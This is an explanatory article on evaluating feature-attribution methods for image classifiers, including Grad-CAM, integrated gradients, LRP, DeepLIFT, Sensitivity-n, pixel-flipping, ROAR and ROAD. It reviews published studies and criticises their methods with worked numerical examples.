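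Removing channels can correct the error caused by the ReLUs between VGG-16's fully connected layers. Suppose the score is 5 − ReLU(2 − a), where a is the activation of a channel, and a = 3. The ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of zero. Setting a to zero switches the ReLU on and lowers the score from 5 to 3, so Ablation-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0.4. HiResCAM would also miss this channel, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

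*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) also argues that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features in an image. It replaces the gradients with terms based on integrated gradients, so it doesn't need a separate run for every channel.

### Comparing the maps

Desai and Ramaswamy compared the two methods by keeping only the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest, such as the top 20%, and measuring how far the class score and the network's confidence fell. They concluded that Ablation-CAM works better than Grad-CAM. They tested AlexNet and VGG-16, whose fully connected layers allow the two methods' weights to differ, as well as Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The methods performed almost equally on ResNet-50, as Desai and Ramaswamy expected, because it has no hidden fully connected layers. The double counting of activations evidently made little difference to which pixels ranked highest.

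Their test measures whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the network to recognize the object. It doesn't measure the effect of removing those pixels and keeping the rest of the image, which is closer to the usual meaning of ablation. For example, a dog's head may be enough for recognition, but the network could also recognize the dog from its body if the head were removed.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM more directly with the effect of removing parts of the image. They covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and computed the rank correlation between the resulting occlusion map and the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified form of the input gradient. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network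 than existing methods. It may be, but a correlation of 0.254 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranks.

The low value for CAM is more surprising, because CAM runs only on networks where its map divides the score exactly. But that division applies to activations in the last layer, and the experiment covered up pixels. Covering a patch changes the activations at many positions, and the change passes through every ReLU in the network. Some of the disagreement may also come from enlarging a coarse grid and from setting negative values to zero, which leaves large parts of a Grad-CAM map tied. Whatever the causes, exact agreement in the last layer is a poor guide to the effect of removing part of the image.

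Both methods remain in use, though researchers often evaluate them against something other than the effect of removal. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola et al., 2026) scored heatmaps from Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM against recordings of where people looked. This can show whether a network and a person rely on similar regions, but a map could closely match human gaze and still be wrong about which regions the network uses.

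### Deleting the highlighted pixels in plant photographs

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) did test removal in *AgroVisNet*. They trained a small, 290,572-parameter convolutional network to recognize diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it classified 99.52% of the test images correctly. They then computed deletion and insertion curves for 200 test images using Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights positions unequally. As a control, they removed or restored pixels in random order.

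| Area under the curve | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

In the deletion test, both heatmaps did worse than a random order: the network's confidence fell more slowly when the pixels they ranked most important were deleted first. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so deleting a compact region can leave most of the useful texture intact. They trust the insertion test more, where the heatmaps did slightly better than the random order.

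Their explanation is plausible, but the random control's results seem inconsistent. Removing a random 30% of an image's pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%. If both tests replace missing pixels in the same way, the random order should therefore have about the same area in each. Instead, the areas are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Mandal and colleagues mention only a blurred baseline, but the deletion test most likely used a harsher replacement, such as black.

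If so, the random order may have done better because it damages the image more. It scatters the replaced pixels over the whole leaf, which resembles noise, while the heatmap order replaces one connected area. This network is sensitive to noise. In a separate test, its accuracy fell to 67.33% at the third of five noise levels and 20.16% at the fifth, but stayed above 90% through the fourth level of blur.

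Mandal and colleagues also multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how much the network's confidence fell. It fell by 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, which they count in favour of Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM's maps were broader, so they hid less of the leaf, and a map that highlighted the entire image evenly would have caused no drop. Deleting connected patches of the same size at random places would be a better control, because it would separate the effect of which region is deleted from the damage that any deletion does.

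## Removing pixels and comparing the output change

The input gradient gives every pixel its own value, unlike Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map. One can check these values by removing pixels and measuring how much the class score changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan did this with GoogLeNet in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), after noticing that the pixels with the largest gradients often lay outside the object.

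In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of these pixels were to the left of or above the camera. Either the network relied on these regions unexpectedly, or the gradient was a poor guide to what it relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues tested this by blacking out the regions and running the network again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need them. The odds in favour of the label rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1, which suggests that the regions had counted slightly against it.

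In the altered photograph, most of the largest gradients still lay outside the camera. A black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline, but brightening it can still change the score, and the gradient measures this sensitivity. The test covers only one photograph, though, and Sundararajan and colleagues judged the gradients for other photographs by eye. Blacking out a whole region also measures the combined effect of its pixels, whose positive and negative contributions can cancel.

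### Dimming the image

They traced the problem to saturation. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and multiplied the brightness of every pixel by a factor α, varied from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). In all 30, the probability of the top label levelled off, usually by α = 0.2. This happened even when the final probability was well below 1. Softmax alone can cause this levelling off, and it was partly responsible in the fireboat example, but here the class score before softmax and the activations in the hidden layers levelled off too.

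The gradients were much larger in dimmed versions of the camera photograph than in the original, where they were nearly zero. At low brightness, the largest gradients were on the camera, and the region above it gained importance only as brightness increased. A saliency map of the original photograph doesn't show this difference in size because it only compares the remaining small gradients with each other.

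Saturation that shows up when all the pixels are dimmed together doesn't necessarily make the gradient wrong about removing one pixel. Suppose an image has 100 pixels with a value of 1 each, and the score is the sum of the pixels up to a maximum of 10. At full brightness every gradient is zero, and removing one pixel leaves the score at 10. Integrated gradients gives each pixel 0.1, because the slope is 1 for the first tenth of the path from black to full brightness and 0 after that.

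| Pixels removed | Actual fall in score | Sum of gradient × input | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Gradient × input is exactly right for up to 90 pixels, and integrated gradients are exactly right only when every pixel goes.

Sundararajan and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient by removing pixels. In each of 150 photographs, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels (10% of the image), 100 at a time. The label's probability fell further with the integrated gradients ranking than with the plain gradient ranking. They cautioned that the probability might fall only because the network had never seen such unnatural images in training.

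The comparison also favours integrated gradients because that method multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness. The plain gradient ignores brightness, so it can give a high rank to pixels that are already nearly black, and blacking these out changes almost nothing. Gradient × input would have been a fairer comparison, because it differs from integrated gradients only in where it takes the gradient.

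### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two other methods start from the class score and divide it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until they reach the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each input of a unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to that unit's sum. If unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ, then input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ

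The version called ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator so that it can't come too close to zero. DeepLIFT divides the difference in score between the image and a baseline image instead, and it replaces xᵢ and zⱼ with their differences from the values they have on the baseline:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

(This is DeepLIFT's original "Rescale" rule.)

Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods are equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the usual slope of each nonlinear function replaced by a different one, followed by a multiplication at each pixel.

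| Method | Slope used at each nonlinear function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP (ε negligible) | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, just like its derivative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore identical to gradient × input. In example (c), where the score was a ReLU of y − 1 and y was 1.1, both methods give 1.1, although removing y lowers the score by only 0.1. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero multiplies y by a slope of (0.1 − 0) / (0.1 + 1), or 1/11, which gives 0.1.

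Ancona and colleagues also proved that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. All three methods therefore give the same attributions in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives these attributions, because dimming the image shrinks every activation by the same factor without turning any ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the whole path. In such a network, the class score would rise in proportion to brightness. GoogLeNet's score did not, so its biases or operations other than ReLU and pooling must have caused the saturation.

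When a network has biases, DeepLIFT generally only approximates integrated gradients, because multiplying the average slopes of successive layers doesn't give the average slope of the whole network. In the experiments the two were usually very close, and DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens. The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply activations together, which ordinary convolutional networks don't do.

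LRP fails with activation functions whose output is not zero when the input is zero. The sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 at z = 0.01. LRP divides the output by the input and uses the result, about 50, as the slope, while the true slope is about 0.25. A few units with z near zero can then receive almost all of the attribution.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues compared these methods with single-pixel ablation, which they call Occlusion-1. Their example of the handwritten zero had suggested that the better method depends on the number of pixels removed. To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method has it if, for every set A of n pixels,

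Σ_{i in A} Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with every pixel in A set to 0)

An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n pixels, the pixels' attributions sum to the change in output when those pixels are removed together. Single-pixel ablation satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, because it sets each pixel's attribution to the change in output when that pixel is removed. When n is the total number of pixels, Sensitivity-n is called completeness. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, and so does DeepLIFT in networks that do not multiply activations together.

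If the model is linear, S = Σ aᵢxᵢ + b, then all five methods give pixel i the attribution aᵢxᵢ. Removing n pixels removes their terms from the sum, so the change in output equals the sum of their attributions for every n. When two pixels interact, the effect of removing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the pixel's separate effect, so Sensitivity-2 then fails for the pair, and no method that assigns one number per pixel can satisfy both.

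Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they compare all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two interacting features, but the score x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear and has no interactions. Single-pixel ablation and integrated gradients are exact for this score for every n, while gradient × input gives the first feature 2x₁², twice the effect of removing it. This exception hardly matters for image classifiers, because their ReLUs combine many pixels and make them interact.

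Since no method could pass exactly, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For a given image and n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels, removed each set, and computed the Pearson correlation between the sets' summed attributions and the resulting changes in the class score. They averaged the correlation over about a thousand images per dataset and repeated this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the pixels. Shah and colleagues later applied much the same test to the filters of a ResNet-50.

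The image networks were:

- a fully connected network and a small convolutional one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each in four versions with different nonlinear functions (ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus);
- a convolutional network with four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, which classified 80.5% of the test images correctly;
- Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, on 1,000 images like those in ImageNet.

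They also tested two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. In all the image tests, pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so setting a pixel to zero made it mid-grey. Removing a pixel from the black background of a digit therefore also changed the image, and background pixels could have nonzero attributions.

### Small and large sets of pixels

Single-pixel ablation predicts the output change best when n, the number of pixels removed, is small. In every experiment, its correlation with the output change starts at 1 for single pixels and falls steadily as n grows. In the simpler networks, the correlation stays rather high even for medium-sized sets, which means the pixels' separate effects nearly add up.

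Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are the better choice for large sets of pixels. They rely on slopes from the whole range between the baseline and the image, where all the pixels are partly missing, and the network is in a similar state when much of its input is removed. Single-pixel ablation measures each pixel's effect with every other pixel in place, so it misses pixels that can substitute for one another, such as those in the middle of the handwritten zero.

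Gradient × input uses only the slope at the intact image, so one would expect it to resemble single-pixel ablation more than integrated gradients do. It did in some cases, such as the fully connected digit network with tanh. Ancona and colleagues recommend LRP alongside integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for large sets of pixels, but in a ReLU network LRP is the same as gradient × input, so it cannot do better there.

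All the gradient-based methods did poorly on Inception-v3, the only large image network in the study. They often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong, which made their maps look grainy. On a film-review network with a single hidden layer, however, all the methods gave almost perfect correlations for nearly every n, because the network behaved almost linearly. The sentiment network of Dhamdhere and colleagues was similarly shallow.

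### Segments instead of pixels

Pixels chosen at random from a large photograph are scattered over the whole image, so removing them takes about the same share of every object. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes removing segments, which are connected patches of similar colour. Its version, Seg-Sensitivity-n, draws 100 random sets of segments and computes the same correlation.

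Gevaert and colleagues repeated both tests 100 times on the same 256 images from each of eight datasets. Relative to their size, the correlations from segments varied less between repetitions than those from pixels, and the improvement was greatest for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They attribute the difference to 100 sets being a tiny sample of all the possible sets of pixels. But the random error of a correlation depends on how many sets are drawn, not on how many exist. With 100 sets, it is about 0.1 for a weak correlation. A more likely reason is that removing a whole segment can take away an ear or a wheel, so the effects differ more between sets and a good attribution has more variation to predict.

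Removing segments instead of single pixels also changes what the test measures. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a method can be good at finding the few pixels that disturb a network most but bad at finding the most important regions. They also score each segment by the average attribution of its pixels, whereas a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the segment would use the sum. The test therefore treats a small segment and a large one as equal if their averages are equal.

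### Disagreement among the tests

The deletion curve, which many papers call pixel flipping, is another way to compare attributions with the effect of removing pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats insertion curves and several other tests as variations of it, and criticizes them all for assuming that features act separately. Pixel flipping depends only on the order of the attributions, mostly at the top of the ranking, whereas Sensitivity-n depends on their sizes and on pixels from the whole ranking.

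Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 attribution methods with a large set of such tests, using a small convolutional network for the digit and clothing datasets and residual networks for the others. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between each pair of tests across images, then averaged it over the methods. Most of these average correlations were relatively low, so a method's attributions can look accurate for one image in a deletion test and inaccurate for the same image in a Sensitivity-n test.

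The replacement value mattered less than the type of test. The table gives the ImageNet correlations between versions of the same test that replace pixels with the dataset's average colour, a blurred copy or random values.

| Test (highest-ranked pixels or segments first) | Average and blur | Average and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of pixels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion of segments | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
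| Deletion until the label changes | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Insertion of pixels | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Insertion probably depends more on the replacement because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, whereas the deletion test replaces only 15% of the pixels. The high values in the first row may also overstate the agreement, because the deletion test averages the raw class score. An image that starts with a high score therefore tends to have a large area under the curve with any replacement, whichever pixels the attribution picks.

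The best method also depended on the test. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over several baseline images) in most tests, but clearly worse in segment deletion and in deletion until the label changes. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit some tests and fine-grained maps suit others. This can't be the whole explanation, because a coarse map like Grad-CAM's should do well when whole segments are deleted.

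The ranking of methods also varied across images and datasets. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but lost on most of the handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues advise engineers to run the comparison on their own network and images instead of relying on published rankings.

### Pixel-flipping scores in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports pixel-flipping scores for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 565 ImageNet photographs. This test replaces pixels with the image's mean colour and measures the area under the curve of the raw class score over the first 20% of removals. A second test, called selectivity, removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels, starting with the patch that has the highest total attribution, until none are left. Lower scores are better in both tests. LRP-γ is a variant of LRP that gives extra weight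 to positive connections.

| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 10.96 | 6.470 | 5.91 | 5.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 6.438 | 5.82 | 4.952 |
| DeepLIFT | 9.32 | 6.049 | 5.29 | 4.515 |
| ε-LRP | 8.17 | 5.489 | 4.91 | 4.280 |
| LRP-γ | 7.89 | 5.078 | 4.43 | 3.931 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 5.640 | 6.15 | 4.344 |

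The two networks' class scores have different scales, so values are comparable only within a column. For methods with adjustable settings, the table uses the settings that did best in this kind of test on 50 separate images.

Integrated gradients do only slightly better than the plain gradient in three of the four columns and worse on VGG-16 pixels, whereas they were clearly ahead in the 2016 test. The baseline is a likely reason. The 2016 test turned pixels black, which matches the black baseline of integrated gradients. The 2026 test keeps the black baseline but replaces pixels with the mean colour, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even though replacing it makes it much brighter. The 2026 test also ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, so pixels that count strongly against the class are also removed early, which raises the score.

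The good results for ε-LRP don't show that gradient × input works well. The two are proven identical in ReLU networks only when ε is negligible, and the table uses an ε of 1 for VGG-16 and 2 for ResNet-50. Values this large dampen the units whose sums are close to zero, which is where gradient × input makes errors like the one in example (c). *Playing the Network Backward* doesn't test gradient × input itself.

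Grad-CAM has the worst pixel score of the six methods in both networks, yet it beats the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT when patches are removed. Its highest-ranked pixels form a connected region, while the other methods' are scattered across the image. Replacing scattered pixels probably does extra damage, as in the plant photographs. The patch test removes squares of the same size for every method, so differences in the shape of the damage affect the scores less.

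The comparison doesn't include a random removal order, which would show how much of each score comes from the damage alone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites experiments in which random attributions did about as well as real methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. It therefore removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and checks that the output stays the same. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of a newer type of vision network, uses both orders and measures the gap between the two curves. It also repeats the test with blurred pixels instead of the mean colour, because the result depends on the replacement.

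## Whether a damaged image is a fair test: retraining and realistic edits

Removing pixels can lower a class score because the network has lost evidence, or because it never trained on anything like an image full of grey or black holes. The second cause is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the images a network trained on and those it has to classify. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the evidence was still there but the first network couldn't use it.

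### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test of attributions called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every pixel of every training and test image, using a trained network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
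4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and averaged the results.

They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the four useful ones remained.

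The main experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). The table gives accuracy in percent with 90% of pixels removed. The edge filter is a second control that ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes at each one, without using the network.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
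| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |

All three attributions did worse than a random order at nearly every fraction of pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues write that they did worse at every fraction, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on Birdsnap when only 10% of the pixels were missing (58.47% accuracy against 60.11%). Without retraining, the same three rankings had lowered accuracy quickly and seemed to work.

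Hooker and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a black baseline but replaced pixels with the average colour, which put the method at a disadvantage. This mismatch can't explain the result for the plain gradient, which has no baseline.

### SmoothGrad and its variants

Input gradients often look grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the graininess by adding random noise to the image several times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy and averaging the results. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Two variants combine the same gradients differently. If g₁, …, g_J are a pixel's gradients on J noisy copies, then

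SmoothGrad = (1/J) × Σ gⱼ

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/J) × Σ gⱼ²

VarGrad = (1/J) × Σ gⱼ² − (SmoothGrad)²

Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 on two noisy copies of an image, and another has a gradient of 1 on both. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0. All three methods also work with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation in place of the plain gradient.

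Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies. With 90% of the pixels removed, the versions that start from the input gradient gave these accuracies:

| Method | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest was almost as accurate as one trained on whole photographs. The two variants did far better than a random ranking. On ImageNet, training without the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%.

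Squaring a single gradient, without any noise, was only slightly better than random, so the improvement needs both the squaring and the averaging. Hooker and colleagues left the reason open, but they noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels. This difference probably matters a lot in this test because neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so a new network can learn to fill in scattered gaps but can't reconstruct a whole missing object.

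### What a new network can learn

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network retrained on the damaged images, rather than that of the network being explained. Suppose that a network recognizes dogs only by their heads, and an attribution correctly marks the head. A new network trained on images with the heads removed will learn to use the body, so accuracy will stay high and the correct attribution will score poorly. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Retraining after pruning creates the same problem, since the remaining filters can take over from the deleted ones.

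Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless or merely redundant. To detect redundancy, they recommend removing many different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. A drop is therefore fairly good evidence for an attribution, but high accuracy is only weak evidence against it.

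*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific problem. ROAR removes pixels in order of their signed attribution, so pixels with large negative values stay until the end, and these often lie on the object. If the attribution is for the probability, a feature can have a negative attribution even though it raises the score of the correct class. Suppose two classes, husky and wolf, both have a score of 0, and a patch of grey fur raises husky by 1 and wolf by 2. The probability of husky falls from 0.5 to 0.27, but a retrained network can still use the fur to tell both animals from a canoe.

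Supplementary results from Hooker and colleagues support this explanation. They also ran the test in reverse, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap, keeping the top 10% by integrated gradients gave 62.64% accuracy. Keeping the bottom 10%, the pixels left after removing the top 90%, gave 60.30%, while keeping a random 10% gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were far more informative than a random sample, as one would expect if the bottom consisted of strongly negative pixels on the bird.

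Ranking by absolute value first removes the pixels with the largest positive and negative attributions. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, this brought the accuracy for integrated gradients to 6% below that for random removal. The slight advantage that Hooker and colleagues got from squaring is consistent with this, because squaring a single attribution map ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. The sign therefore accounts for much of the worse-than-random result, but not for the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared.

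Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and retrain only the final classification layer, which leaves the original feature extractor unchanged. They also remove pixels by absolute value and retrain the same layer. A larger area between the two accuracy curves indicates a better attribution. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the areas were 2.84 for the input gradient, 9.58 for SmoothGrad, 13.04 for gradient × input, 21.50 for integrated gradients and 30.07 for integrated gradients with added noise.

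This ranking is more plausible than ROAR's, and the frozen layers keep the test closer to the network in question. But Cai and colleagues treat the fact that integrated gradients beat the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as evidence for their tests, because theory had led them to expect it. This is circular, since the tests are supposed to check the theory. Keeping pixels, as in the Ablation-CAM comparison, also doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

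The shape of an attribution map also affects the results. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, accuracy for integrated gradients did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage, and blurring its own method's maps did improve their results. As Song, Cha and Seo (2023) explain in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, so a better ROAR result after blurring is not evidence of a better explanation.

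### Class information in the shape of the hole

A new network can also learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a perfect attribution marks the object. Removing the object leaves a grey hole on the same side. The new network only has to find the hole, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect attribution fails the test.

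Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested whether this happens with real attributions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution would remove. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

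They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a new network can reach. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is what the remaining pixel values reveal to someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image, and it is zero if the holes are visible.

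In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. With grey holes, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, so all the information about the class comes from the mask. If the holes were filled so well that nobody could find them, the equation would be 0 = 0 + 1 − 1, and the attribution would pass the test.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes from the surrounding pixels. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognize the averages. A small network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with the average colour, but was much less accurate when they were filled with this method.

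### How the rankings changed

Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the three noisy versions of each. They removed pixels in both orders, starting either with the most important or with the least important, where a good method should keep accuracy high. For integrated gradients and its variants, retraining gave these rankings, from best to worst:

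| Replacement | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | plain, VarGrad, squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad |
| Filled from neighbours | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad |

When removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, SmoothGrad ranked best under one order of removal and worst under the other. When the holes were filled in instead, it ranked best under both orders, and the two variants that had done well in the original ROAR experiments came last.

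Filling the holes raised the Spearman correlation between the rankings from the two orders from −0.01 to 0.61 across all eight methods. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, while ROAR took 3,903.

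They suggest that leaks through the mask cause much of the disagreement between the two orders. This explanation is less convincing for the tests without retraining, where filling the holes improved the correlation about as much, from 0.01 to 0.58. A network that has never trained on masked images has had no chance to learn what the masks mean, so the improvement there more likely comes from the images looking less strange.

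Rankings can also be consistent but wrong. A single missing pixel is easy to restore from its neighbours, so ROAD removes little information when an attribution is scattered and much more when it marks a connected region. Song and colleagues found that blurrier masks tend to do better in ROAD as well. ROAD also changes what the ablation measures, because the baseline is now the pixel's surroundings. In the middle of an evenly coloured wing, the replacement is the same colour as the original, so removing a pixel there has almost no effect.

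*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers to guard against leaks, and its own method had the largest gap between the two removal orders on all three. It describes the replacement only as "a fixed imputer". If that means a constant colour, the removed regions are as visible as they would be without ROAD.

### Changing a property by degrees

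An alternative is to change something meaningful in the image and keep the rest realistic. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, study properties such as the colour of a dog's fur. They give a photograph and a written instruction to a generative model that edits the photograph. The model builds the edited image in many small steps, and at each step it makes one prediction with the instruction and one without. A number called the guidance scale sets how far the result moves from the prediction without the instruction towards, or past, the one with it. Raising the scale from 1 to 15 gradually turns a light-furred dog into a dark-furred one.

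They then run the classifier on each version and estimate how quickly its output F changes with the property x. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of this slope over n versions:

score = (1/n) × Σ |∂F/∂x|

The method calculates the slopes from differences between the network's outputs for successive images, so it needs neither backpropagation nor access to the network's weights. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step, so scores are comparable only if the steps are the same.

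The score extends an earlier measure from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). For a property that is either absent (0) or present (1), the causal concept effect is the difference between two average outputs,

CaCE = E[F | do(X = 1)] − E[F | do(X = 0)]

where the averages run over many images. This is an ablation effect with a property in place of a pixel. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, an earlier version of their paper, show that with only two versions of one image their score reduces to |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the effect for that image. Averaging this over many images still doesn't generally give the causal concept effect, because the absolute value prevents opposite effects from cancelling.

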